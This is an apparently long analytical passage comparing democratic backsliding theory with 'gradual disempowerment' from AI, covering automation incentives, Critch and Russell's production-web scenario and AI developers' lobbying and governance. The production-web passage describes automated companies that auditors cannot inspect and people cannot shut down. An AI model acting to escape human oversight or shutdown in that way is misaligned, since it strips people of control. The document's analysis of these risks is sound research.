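The larger difficulty is that the fairly good evidence concerns rulers who were never accountable, who find it easier to stay that way when they don't need their citizens' money. But gradual disempowerment requires that citizens who already hold their government to account would lose that power once it no longer needed them. The oil studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether this happens. Norway is an encouraging case, but its government still taxes workers and staffs its ministries and army with Norwegians, so oil has removed only part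 of its need for citizens' money and it still needs their work.

### When one remedy creates another dependence

If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state. The government now needs citizens because their earnings help fund it. If it instead collected money from automated companies and paid citizens, they would lose their economic leverage over the government and depend on it for income, which it could cut or make conditional. Their income would be safe only as long as the state continued to serve them, and automation would be weakening its reasons to do so.

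Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about culture. If the state regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more power over what they hear, including about the state itself. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help with that, but it would also leave the government more exposed to the media's influence on voters.

On this argument, a remedy in one place can weaken people somewhere else. It doesn't follow that redistribution would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues include taxes on AI revenue among their proposals. The form of redistribution probably matters a good deal. A monthly payment that a minister can suspend makes people more dependent than owning shares in AI companies outright, provided the courts protect their ownership.

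### Whether votes and property would still bind

Critics can reply that people don't have to be useful to keep a vote or a share in a company. Pensioners in many democracies pay little tax on work and don't serve in the army, yet governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Shareholders receive dividends without working for the company. If voters could remove a government that stopped their payments, its new leverage over them would be weak.

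Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but replacing one politician with another would change less if both relied on AI systems for advice. A government would also lose less by rolling back civil liberties once people contributed little to the economy or to public revenue. Pensioners are not a decisive counterexample, because they vote alongside working people who expect to retire one day and whom the government still needs.

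On property, Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve their rights. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was strong at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. The example suggests that owners of old assets can lose influence during rapid growth even if nobody confiscates anything, which is relative disempowerment. It supports only part of the reply, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and their case provides little evidence about whether a state would stop enforcing property rights.

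Votes and property rights depend on officials and courts to uphold them, so they are not independent safeguards. But officials often follow rules long after the interests that produced those rules have gone. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why this habit might weaken, but they don't show how fast it would. If it took a decade, there would be time to build other protections.

### Repairing a check

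The difference between capture and loss of force matters most when people try to restore a check. In Benin, President Patrice Talon won over other elites after 2016, and the Constitutional Court allowed elections with no real opposition in 2019 and 2021. Then one of his key allies left the court to pursue other political ambitions. Riedl and colleagues recount that the court ordered the electoral commission to let opposition parties compete in 2023, and they won a minority bloc in the legislature. The change in the court's membership helped restore part of the check because the electoral commission still followed the court's orders.

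Ecuador recovered some ground in a similar way. Correa's chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, turned against him and used a referendum to repeal indefinite presidential re-election. Such recoveries are exceptions, and Riedl and colleagues place the turning point at around ten years of backsliding. But reformers in such countries at least know that they need to replace the loyalists, repeal the laws that protect them and win enough elections to do both.

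Appointing new judges will not restore a court that has lost its force. The court needs people who can punish the government for ignoring it by withholding something the government cannot easily get elsewhere. Several of the proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment* would not give people this leverage. AI delegates that argue on citizens' behalf could help them understand and press their case, but would give them nothing to withhold. Subsidies could keep people in important jobs, but a government that doesn't need those workers can stop paying. Rules that require human oversight are more promising, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and states will try to get around them if following them sacrifices much value. They also expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

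A stronger check might be built into the systems themselves, so that an automated tax office or police force would stop running unless an elected body regularly renewed its authority. Legislators would then once again have something to withhold. This would work only if the government could not quietly remove the requirement. The people best placed to insist on it are voters, workers and officials whom the government still needs.

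## What backsliding theory assumes about intention

Formal theories of backsliding start with a leader who chooses his steps to reach a goal. They mostly teach voters, courts and opposition parties how to judge that leader's motives and deter him from going further. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that has no such leader, so it matters how much of the theory depends on having one.

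### One leader, one restrainer and the voters

Grillo and colleagues combine recent models of backsliding into a general model with three players. The incumbent holds executive office. The restrainer, such as a court or the opposition, has the power to resist him. The electorate decides whether to keep him in office.

The incumbent moves first, choosing how far to subvert democracy, which Grillo and colleagues write as ρ (zero means no subversion). The restrainer then decides whether to oppose him. Opposing him lowers her payoff by *c* and defeats the attempt with probability *q*, while an unopposed attempt always succeeds. Success can widen the range of policies open to him, from between −*z* and *z* to between −(*z* + ρ) and *z* + ρ. It can also raise his chance of staying in office after voters have turned against him. Finally, he proposes a policy, and the electorate decides whether to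 support him.

All three players care about how close the final policy is to the one they prefer, and the incumbent also values office for its own sake. The restrainer therefore opposes him only when *q*, the chance that opposition works, times the harm she would prevent is greater than *c*, what she loses by opposing him. If opposition has a 40 percent chance of working and she loses 3 by opposing him, she will fight a reform that would harm her by 10, because 0.4 × 10 = 4, but not one that would harm her by 7, because 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. An incumbent who can work this out will propose the smaller reform, deliberately keeping his steps small to avoid a fight.

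The models assume only that the incumbent has goals and chooses ρ to serve them; he doesn't have to dislike democracy. Grillo and colleagues note that an incumbent who cares only about policy may still manipulate elections to get the policy he wants. In a model by Luo and Przeworski that they review, a popular incumbent subverts democracy because voters will keep him anyway, and an unpopular one does so because he has no other way to stay in office. Grillo and colleagues avoid the term "democratic erosion" because to them it suggests a spontaneous process, while every theory in their review assumes choices by "goal-oriented actors".

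Gradual disempowerment fits backsliding theory's premise, as worded, that actors have goals, since firms and ministries have goals too. But it departs from the narrower assumption that a single actor chooses the combined effect of all the changes.

### Voters who cannot see a leader's motives

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model voters who don't know what their leader wants. He may be an ideologue, who wants a far-reaching policy change and needs an institutional reform to carry it out, but has no further use for the power the reform gives him. Or he may be a closet autocrat, who wants the same policy and also wants the power for its own sake.

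In the version that Grillo and colleagues present, policy runs from 0, where it stands now, to 1, which either type of leader would like. A reform of size ρ lets him move policy as far as ρ. Voters prefer a policy β somewhere in between. They think there is a probability α that he is a closet autocrat, and they lose a further ρ² if he is. If they replace him, policy goes back to 0. When both types would propose the same reform, the proposal reveals nothing about him, and voters do better to keep him if

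−(ρ − β)² − αρ² ≥ −β²

which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

If β is 0.5 and voters are sure the incumbent is an ideologue, they will accept any reform up to the maximum of 1. If they think there is a one in four chance he is a closet autocrat, their limit drops to 0.8. A closet autocrat can then propose 0.8, just as an ideologue would, and stay in office. Voters learn of their mistake only when he uses the power for something else.

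Citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism can therefore still help bring it about, which is the result Chiopris and colleagues stress most. A survey experiment they ran in Poland supported the model's implications. Voters can also set a limit low enough to separate the two types, but a leader who stays within that limit can't deliver the policy voters want. Jelnov and Senkov, in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, apply the same uncertainty to emergencies, when a restrictive policy could be a sincere response or the start of authoritarian rule. Doubt about whether there is any threat also divides people who work to defend democracy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

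Motives matter so much in this model because the extra harm, ρ², occurs only if the leader is a closet autocrat. With automation, the harm doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A tax office that buys an AI system to clear a backlog probably has exactly the motive it states. Voters who knew this and judged the purchase by its motive would be less careful as a result. They would set α at zero and accept the largest reform on offer, but the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear could still follow.

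### Parties that hold back from fear of revenge

In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) ask why politicians who could lawfully tilt elections often choose not to. In their model, two parties each have an even chance of winning each election, but the party in office can raise its own chance, for instance by redrawing districts. Each party holds back as long as the other does, and if either tilts an election, both do so from then on.

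This restraint lasts only if neither party can tilt elections very far and both can tilt them to a similar extent. In fair elections, where each party has an even chance of winning, a party that has just won office can expect to hold it for two terms in a row. If both parties can raise their chance of re-election to 60 percent, the one that breaks the truce can expect 2.5 terms instead, and over the long run each still governs half the time. If both can reach 95 percent, it can expect twenty terms, which may be worth the permanent fight that follows. The threat of revenge also fails to deter the stronger party when the two are unequal. If one can reach 90 percent and the other only 60, the stronger party will govern about 80 percent of the time once the truce ends.

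Helmke and colleagues think the United States has become unequal in this way. The law forbids statutes that openly target voters by party, but it permits gerrymandering, which weakens urban voters, and voter ID laws, which restrict poorer and minority voters more than others. Once those groups had sorted heavily into one party, rules that looked neutral gave the other party more room to tilt elections and less exposure to retaliation. They don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

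This kind of deterrence needs a party united enough to weigh a future loss and restrain its own members, and a rival that can tell when the truce is over. Two parties in a legislature usually meet both requirements, but a large number of separate agencies or firms might not.

### Twenty agencies and no leader

Now suppose there is no incumbent, only twenty agencies under pressure to automate. With invented numbers, each agency can automate a decision its officials now make, and gains 2 by doing so. Each adoption also does harm worth 5, because it leaves fewer officials in government who understand such decisions well enough to question them. All twenty agencies share that harm equally, so an agency that automates bears only 0.25 of the 5 and ends up 1.75 better off than if it had not automated, whatever the others do.

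| Agencies that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each agency that holds back | Total for all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.75 | −0.25 | −3 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −30 |
| 19 | −2.75 | −4.75 | −57 |
| 20 | −3 | – | −60 |

All twenty adopt, and each ends at minus 3. None wanted this outcome, but none could have done better by refusing alone, since an agency that holds back while the other nineteen adopt ends at minus 4.75. A single department running all twenty offices would have automated nothing, because it would have borne the full harm of 5 for each gain of 2. The harm therefore results from dividing the decision among twenty agencies, whereas an aggrandizer does harm because he wants for himself the control that others lose.

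If a minister punishes one agency severely enough to make it stop automating, total harm falls only from 100 to 95, because the other nineteen continue. The punished agency also ends up worse off than when it was automating. But a penalty above 1.75 on every agency that automates stops all twenty, so it never has to be imposed.

The result depends on how harmful each adoption is. If each adoption did a total harm of 1 across the twenty agencies instead of 5, they would all still adopt, and each would end up better off by 1. Many useful technologies have probably spread this way, so pressure to adopt AI isn't evidence of a trap unless the shared harm is larger than the private gain. Critics of gradual disempowerment can accept the whole argument about competition and still doubt that the harm is that large.

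### How competition raises the stakes

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is behind the technology. If not, they classify the harm as diffusion of responsibility. They then sort the remaining harms by what the creators expected or intended. Their real-world example of diffusion is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage.

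In the production web, a fictional scenario, rival software companies sell tools that help managers run their firms, and managers find they can automate nearly all of their own work. Firms that insist on keeping people can't match their rivals' prices. Living standards rise in most countries, and many of the people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Meanwhile, automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and freight trade more and more with one another, until they need no outside input. Auditors learn little because the companies leave few records that a person can read. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.

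The example of the twenty agencies leaves out the step in which fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies. Because of that preference, each firm that automates makes automation more valuable for the next. Suppose that an agency's gain from automating rises by 0.1 for every other agency that has already automated. An agency that holds out against nineteen adopters now gives up 3.65 instead of 1.75, although each agency still ends at minus 1.1 if all twenty automate. A penalty of 2 would stop the first agency from automating, but it would not be enough to make any agency go back once all of them had automated. On these assumptions, an early rule can be much milder than a late one.

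Kulveit and colleagues give more reasons to expect the gain to grow, none of which requires anyone to seek power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, and few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. People also have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, so skilled workers become scarcer before the machines are ready, and employers then need the machines more.

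One of the incentives on their list is less benign, because a government that values control may prefer AI systems to officials, who can refuse orders or build their own power bases. Competitive pressure and a leader who intends to concentrate power can therefore both lead a ministry to replace officials with AI, and an observer may find it hard to tell which was the cause.

Critch and Russell present the production web as a story. It shows that the outcome is conceivable without anyone intending harm, but not how likely it is. The story also depends on owners and regulators failing to act for many years while the economy changes. The 2010 crash is weak evidence for such long inaction, since people noticed it and responded quickly.

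### Whether backsliding needs intent at all

Political scientists disagree about how much intent the concept of backsliding requires. In *Unwelcome Change*, Waldner and Lust (2018) first define backsliding as a deterioration of the qualities associated with democratic governance, without mentioning intent. They worry that this definition would count every quarrel over district boundaries, so they require a decline in at least two of competition, participation and accountability, and describe backsliding as consisting of "clearly intended efforts" to change them. They use intent to exclude false positives, which is a reason to require it when counting past cases but doesn't show that democracy can decline only through deliberate action.

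In *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, Laebens (2023) includes intent in her definition of executive aggrandizement, which is an attempt by an elected leader to weaken horizontal and vertical constraints at more or less the same time. Nobody can observe a leader's wishes directly, so she treats attacking both kinds of constraint at once as a likely sign that the leader wants to undermine the system. To find candidate cases, she looks for countries where V-Dem's expert ratings fell on at least one measure of each kind of constraint.

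That inference is reasonable for purges of judges or harassment of journalists, which rarely happen by accident. It is less clear for other measures on her list, such as how well bodies like an ombudsman oversee the executive and whether the electoral commission has the capacity to do its job. If an ombudsman can't follow automated decisions and a commission has lost its skilled staff, both scores could fall in a country whose leader wanted neither result. Laebens also checks cases against other sources, which should catch some of these errors. But as governments automate, it will become less safe to infer from a pattern of decline that a leader wanted it.

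Others think intent matters most. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024) blames democracies' failure to constrain the "predatory political ambitions" of certain elected leaders more than any failure to deliver what citizens need. The Geneva Observer's *Democracies Are Not “Backsliding”* points out that many aspiring authoritarians have a plan, often partly copied from others. Poland's ruling party, for example, could imitate Orbán's stalling tactics with the European Union. This is good evidence that plans explain some well-known cases, but researchers who choose cases for their famous leaders will naturally find leaders' plans in them.

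Gerschewski (2021), in *Erosion or decay?*, leaves more room for decline that nobody plans. He proposes sorting explanations by whether the cause comes from outside (erosion) or inside (decay). Institutions can decay because their rules leave loopholes for someone to exploit, but also because the rules create unintended and perverse incentives, which requires no exploiter. Outside influence can be unintentional too, as when values spread from one country to another without anyone promoting them. His use of "erosion" differs from the one Grillo and colleagues reject, because his includes outside forces that act strategically, such as a foreign government that sponsors changes abroad.

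Gradual disempowerment seems to be partly erosion in Gerschewski's sense, because AI is a new force from outside democratic institutions, and partly decay, because the budget rules that reward an agency for cutting staff come from inside government. The twenty agencies are closer to decay, because the problem lies in how burdens and benefits are distributed. That points towards changing the budget rules, whereas pure erosion would point towards keeping the outside force out.

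Licia Cianetti and Seán Hanley make a different complaint in *The End of the Backsliding Paradigm* (2021). They argue that scholars who once expected every country to move towards democracy now risk making the same mistake in reverse, with a one-size-fits-all story that hides the halting paths of many troubled democracies. They object more to the assumption of a single path than to the focus on a single leader. In *Why we must go beyond the “backsliding paradigm”* (2021), they remark that talk of democratic recession already covers things as different as dictatorships clamping down and the power of big technology companies. Extending the term to gradual disempowerment would stretch it further, and would be useful only if the same remedies worked there too.

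### What still works without an aggrandizer

Removing the leader has worked fairly well against executive aggrandizement. Laebens found 26 cases between 1989 and 2019, and in most of them the incumbent was eventually forced out, by democratic procedures or otherwise. Only a minority ended with the incumbent destroying democracy. Replacing the head of one of the twenty agencies would achieve much less, because the successor would face the same gain of 1.75. Even if voters replaced the whole government, the new one might automate at the same speed.

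Fear of retaliation could still restrain agencies in theory. If the gains and harms in the example recur every year, each of the twenty could hold back as long as the others did. An agency that broke the agreement would gain 1.75 in the year before the others followed and lose 3 in every year after that, so it would end up worse off. But a single breach ends the restraint for everyone, and a breach is far more likely among twenty agencies than between two parties. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance every year of getting a new head who automates regardless. The chance of a year without a breach would be 90 percent for two and only 36 percent for twenty. Among thousands of firms, the restraint would hardly last a week.

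A rule that binds every agency avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to prove a bad motive or work out who started. It may also be easier to pass than a limit on an aggrandizer, who is worse off under the limit and will use his office to remove it. Under the penalty, each of the twenty agencies ends at zero instead of minus 3, so even the most eager adopter has a reason to vote for it.

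This agreement disappears if some agencies gain much more than others. An agency that gained 6 from automating would end up 1 ahead even after all the others had automated, so it would oppose the rule. Kulveit and colleagues observe that companies building AI already have an incentive to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits. Whether these companies count as aggrandizers depends on how they use their influence.

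A binding rule also has to cover every relevant actor. Critch and Russell warn that rules adopted in only a few places may just determine where harmful algorithms run. They add that audits of single companies can miss harm that arises from interactions among many companies, and propose one or more institutions able to monitor computing and communications across the whole economy. An aggrandizing executive would have an obvious reason to seek control of an overseer with that much information.

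## Whether AI developers and automating firms act as aggrandizers

An AI company can't dismiss a judge or rewrite an election law. To get a rule changed, it has to persuade, fund or sue a public official. Political scientists used the term "aggrandizer" to describe elected leaders, so no company will fit it exactly. Four tests drawn from their accounts can still show how closely a company resembles an aggrandizer.

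1. It seeks more authority for itself, meaning the power to make decisions that bind other people.
2. It weakens the people or institutions that could check it.
3. It does this by lawful means.
4. It makes its gains hard to reverse.

The first test matters most, because nearly every company wants more money but few want to govern anyone. The third test excludes almost no companies. Lawfulness mattered to Bermeo because voters or elected officials had approved each step. A company can get such approval only through officials who act in its favour. The fourth test distinguishes Orbán, who gave loyalists longer terms, from a politician who wins a vote that the next parliament can undo.

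The answer is different for AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, than for the far more numerous firms that buy AI to automate ordinary work.

### What developers spend on politics

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method.

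Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Over the same period, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million.

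Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying over nine months, and OpenAI spent about $3.8 million. Anthropic asks for stricter rules more often than OpenAI does, so the size of a company's lobbying budget is poor evidence that it wants to weaken a check. The positions it lobbies for are better evidence, but American companies have to disclose only which subjects they raised, not which side they took.

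Antitrust protection for competitors that share information was among the subjects OpenAI raised, according to Infobae. This protection could let developers warn one another about a dangerous model, or agree to slow down, without breaking competition law. It would also exempt a few very large companies from part of the law that stops them from acting together. A company could make this request because it wants to be safer or because it wants more control over its market.

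Election spending is easier to interpret because it has named targets. In 2026, two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the networks' model to a cryptocurrency group that built a large fund to punish opponents of its preferred rules and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, drew its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

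Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future was spending to keep someone who had written a law on developers from entering Congress, which comes close to the second test. But the head of another leading developer had helped to fund Public First, which spent more, so developers don't behave like a ruling party with a common plan.

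The money also did not reliably buy obedience. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, many of them in safe seats. Its rival, Public First, spent more than $63 million, compared with Leading the Future's $54 million or more, and won ten of seventeen races. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future had supported with over $2 million in Florida's race for governor, endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman also dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected.

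Some individuals have given far more than these sums. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent about $224 million in Texas alone, but Democrats still won nearly all the statewide races there. Musk also has interests in rockets, cars and social media, so not all of his giving should be counted as an attempt to free AI from regulation.

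The money may do more to prevent new laws than these results suggest. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. An aggrandizer usually has to change the rules to gain power, whereas a developer that faces few rules benefits when no new ones pass. Blocking a new check fits the second test less well than removing an old one, but in a fast-moving industry the effect on the public could be similar.

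### Overriding state laws

Some companies and their trade groups have also tried to remove existing checks. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so many of the binding rules on developers come from the states. A federal law can override, or preempt, those rules.

The attempt began with a defeat for the industry on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection from inconsistent and costly compliance.

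Federal pressure had some effect on the states. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act. In May, before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

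xAI's lawsuit meets the second and third tests plainly, since the company used lawful means against a law that bound it. Elsewhere, elected officials supplied most of the force. A company can ask for an executive order but can't issue one, and Trump had reasons of his own to want fewer state laws.

It is less clear whether the companies wanted authority for themselves. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, says they want one set of rules for fifty states. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), is that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that could verify them. A company with no political ambitions would object to that too. At the same event, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed that Congress find the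 strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Companies' reactions to such a law would help reveal their motives, because a company that mainly wants consistency should be willing to accept a strict national rule, while one that wants fewer limits will oppose it as strongly as it opposed the state rules.

By December 2026, little of the push looked likely to last. Connecticut's governor had signed a broad AI law although Schruers's group had asked for a veto (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats had by then won both chambers of Congress,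 and many had promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Utah bill's Republican author had beaten a sitting state senator and planned to bring the bill back.

Even a clear lobbying success proved fragile. After Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted the shipments. Members of both parties now want a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China. Permission to sell a chip is also a commercial gain and gives Nvidia no authority over anyone.

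### Control that is hard to take back

Developers have done more to secure control over their own companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped preserve another limit, the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's board. OpenAI had planned to end that control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with them.

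Anthropic's plan to go public goes further in protecting the people in charge. Its seven founders will jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate trust, meant to represent the company's public purpose, elects a majority of the board. The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, and the company warned investors that the arrangement could make directors harder to remove, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

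Once most of the founders have left, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If one group comes up for election each year, it takes at least two elections to replace a majority. The trust may not be an independent check on the founders either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

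This structure meets the fourth test better than anything developers have achieved in Washington. But it protects the founders from shareholders, who may well want more profit and less caution. The company must still obey the same laws. Anthropic says it needs this freedom to serve the public. The structure would matter much more to citizens if governments came to rely on Anthropic for work they could no longer do themselves, because neither voters nor investors could then easily replace the people who run the company.

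Anthropic also relaxed its own safety policy in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. No outside body could enforce the pledge, so dropping it didn't weaken a check in the sense of the second test. But it showed that a promise can do little to restrain a company that believes its rivals will continue development.

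### Developers that ask for limits

Other parts of the record are hard to reconcile with aggrandizement, because leaders who want fewer checks don't usually offer to let inspectors in. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI also called that month for mandatory national safety rules.

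The offer's value depends on what the inspectors can do. If the company can dismiss an evaluator or keep the findings private, the evaluator informs the company but does little to constrain it. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic keeps the commitment on evaluators in its filing but treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to help build its next AI systems.

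The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems;
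- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

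Under the definition of accountability that Lührmann and colleagues use, a constraint requires someone who can impose a sanction, and none of the four layers clearly gives anyone that power. But the Accord is a poor example for the second test because it doesn't remove any existing check. It may be more relevant to the first, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that governments might later turn into law. If that happens, a handful of companies will have written much of the law that governs them and their competitors.

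A sceptical reading of developers' support for binding rules is that the rules protect the companies already at the top. Suppose that audits and reports cost every covered developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the Utah bill's heaviest duties began, would spend 2 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent. The largest developers might think that worth paying to make it harder for smaller ones to catch up.

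Supporters of such rules can reply that the bills already exempt small companies. Both the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which very few can afford. The sceptical reading also makes it hard to explain why OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a group that opposes strict rules, if those rules would protect OpenAI. It fits the venture capitalists' opposition better, since they invest in young companies and would lose out if regulation favoured established ones.

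Both sides tend to understate how much the two readings overlap. A developer that sincerely wants to slow down, but would lose too much by doing so alone, will ask for a rule that binds everyone. So will a developer that wants to burden its competitors. The two should differ over enforcement, because only the sincere one has a reason to accept a regulator it can't influence and penalties large enough to hurt it.

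### Firms that automate to save money

Most companies that adopt AI have no comparable political programme. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question both times.

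These figures suggest that adoption is spreading faster than the profits from it. Many firms are probably acting on hope, or on fear of what their competitors will do. Neither motive involves a wish to govern, but a firm can weaken a check on power without intending to.

An insurer with 400 claims handlers might automate three-quarters of their work and keep 100 of them. A strike by all 400 would have stopped claims processing, but a strike by the remaining 100 would stop only a quarter of it, and the insurer might be able to automate that quarter too. The insurer would have broken no law. It couldn't easily reverse the change, because the other 300 would have left and few people would be training to replace them. The result would be the same whether its managers wanted only to cut costs or to break the union.

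The insurer fails the first test because it seeks no authority over anyone outside the company. It partly meets the second and fourth tests if they concern effects, but if they concern purposes, it meets neither unless its managers wanted to weaken the union.

| Test | AI developers | Firms that automate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks more authority for itself | Partly, where they write the standards that will bind them and others | No, in the ordinary case |
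| Weakens those who could check it | Some do, while others fund the opposite side | Often, as a side effect on workers |
| Uses lawful means | Yes, in lobbying, donations and lawsuits | Yes, in the ordinary case |
| Makes its gains hard to reverse | Yes for control of Anthropic, but not so far in government | Partly, where skills and staff are lost |

No developer clearly meets all four tests in its dealings with the state. Together, developers look more like a rich, divided interest group than like Orbán's party, though xAI's lawsuit and the campaign against Bores come closer to aggrandizement. Ordinary firms fit the model even less well, and they matter more to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which depends on millions of decisions like the insurer's.

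The fight over state laws has little effect on those decisions. Even the original FRONTIER Act would have left states free to regulate firms that use AI, as Broadband Breakfast notes. If the developers' lobbying failed completely, the insurer would therefore still be free to automate unless a state decided otherwise.

### Power that concentrates without a grab

A company's owners could still gain power if the company fails the first test. Markets could bring them more without any of them seeking it, which is one reason Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects power concentration if alignment is solved.

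In an example with invented numbers, an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. The richest tenth of people earn 30 percent of the wages and own 80 percent of the capital, so they receive 18 + 32 = 50, or half of the total. AI then doubles output and eliminates wages, so all 200 goes to owners. Even if nobody's share of the capital changes and no owner breaks a law or lobbies anyone, the richest tenth now receive 160, or 80 percent. Everyone else receives 40, down from 50.

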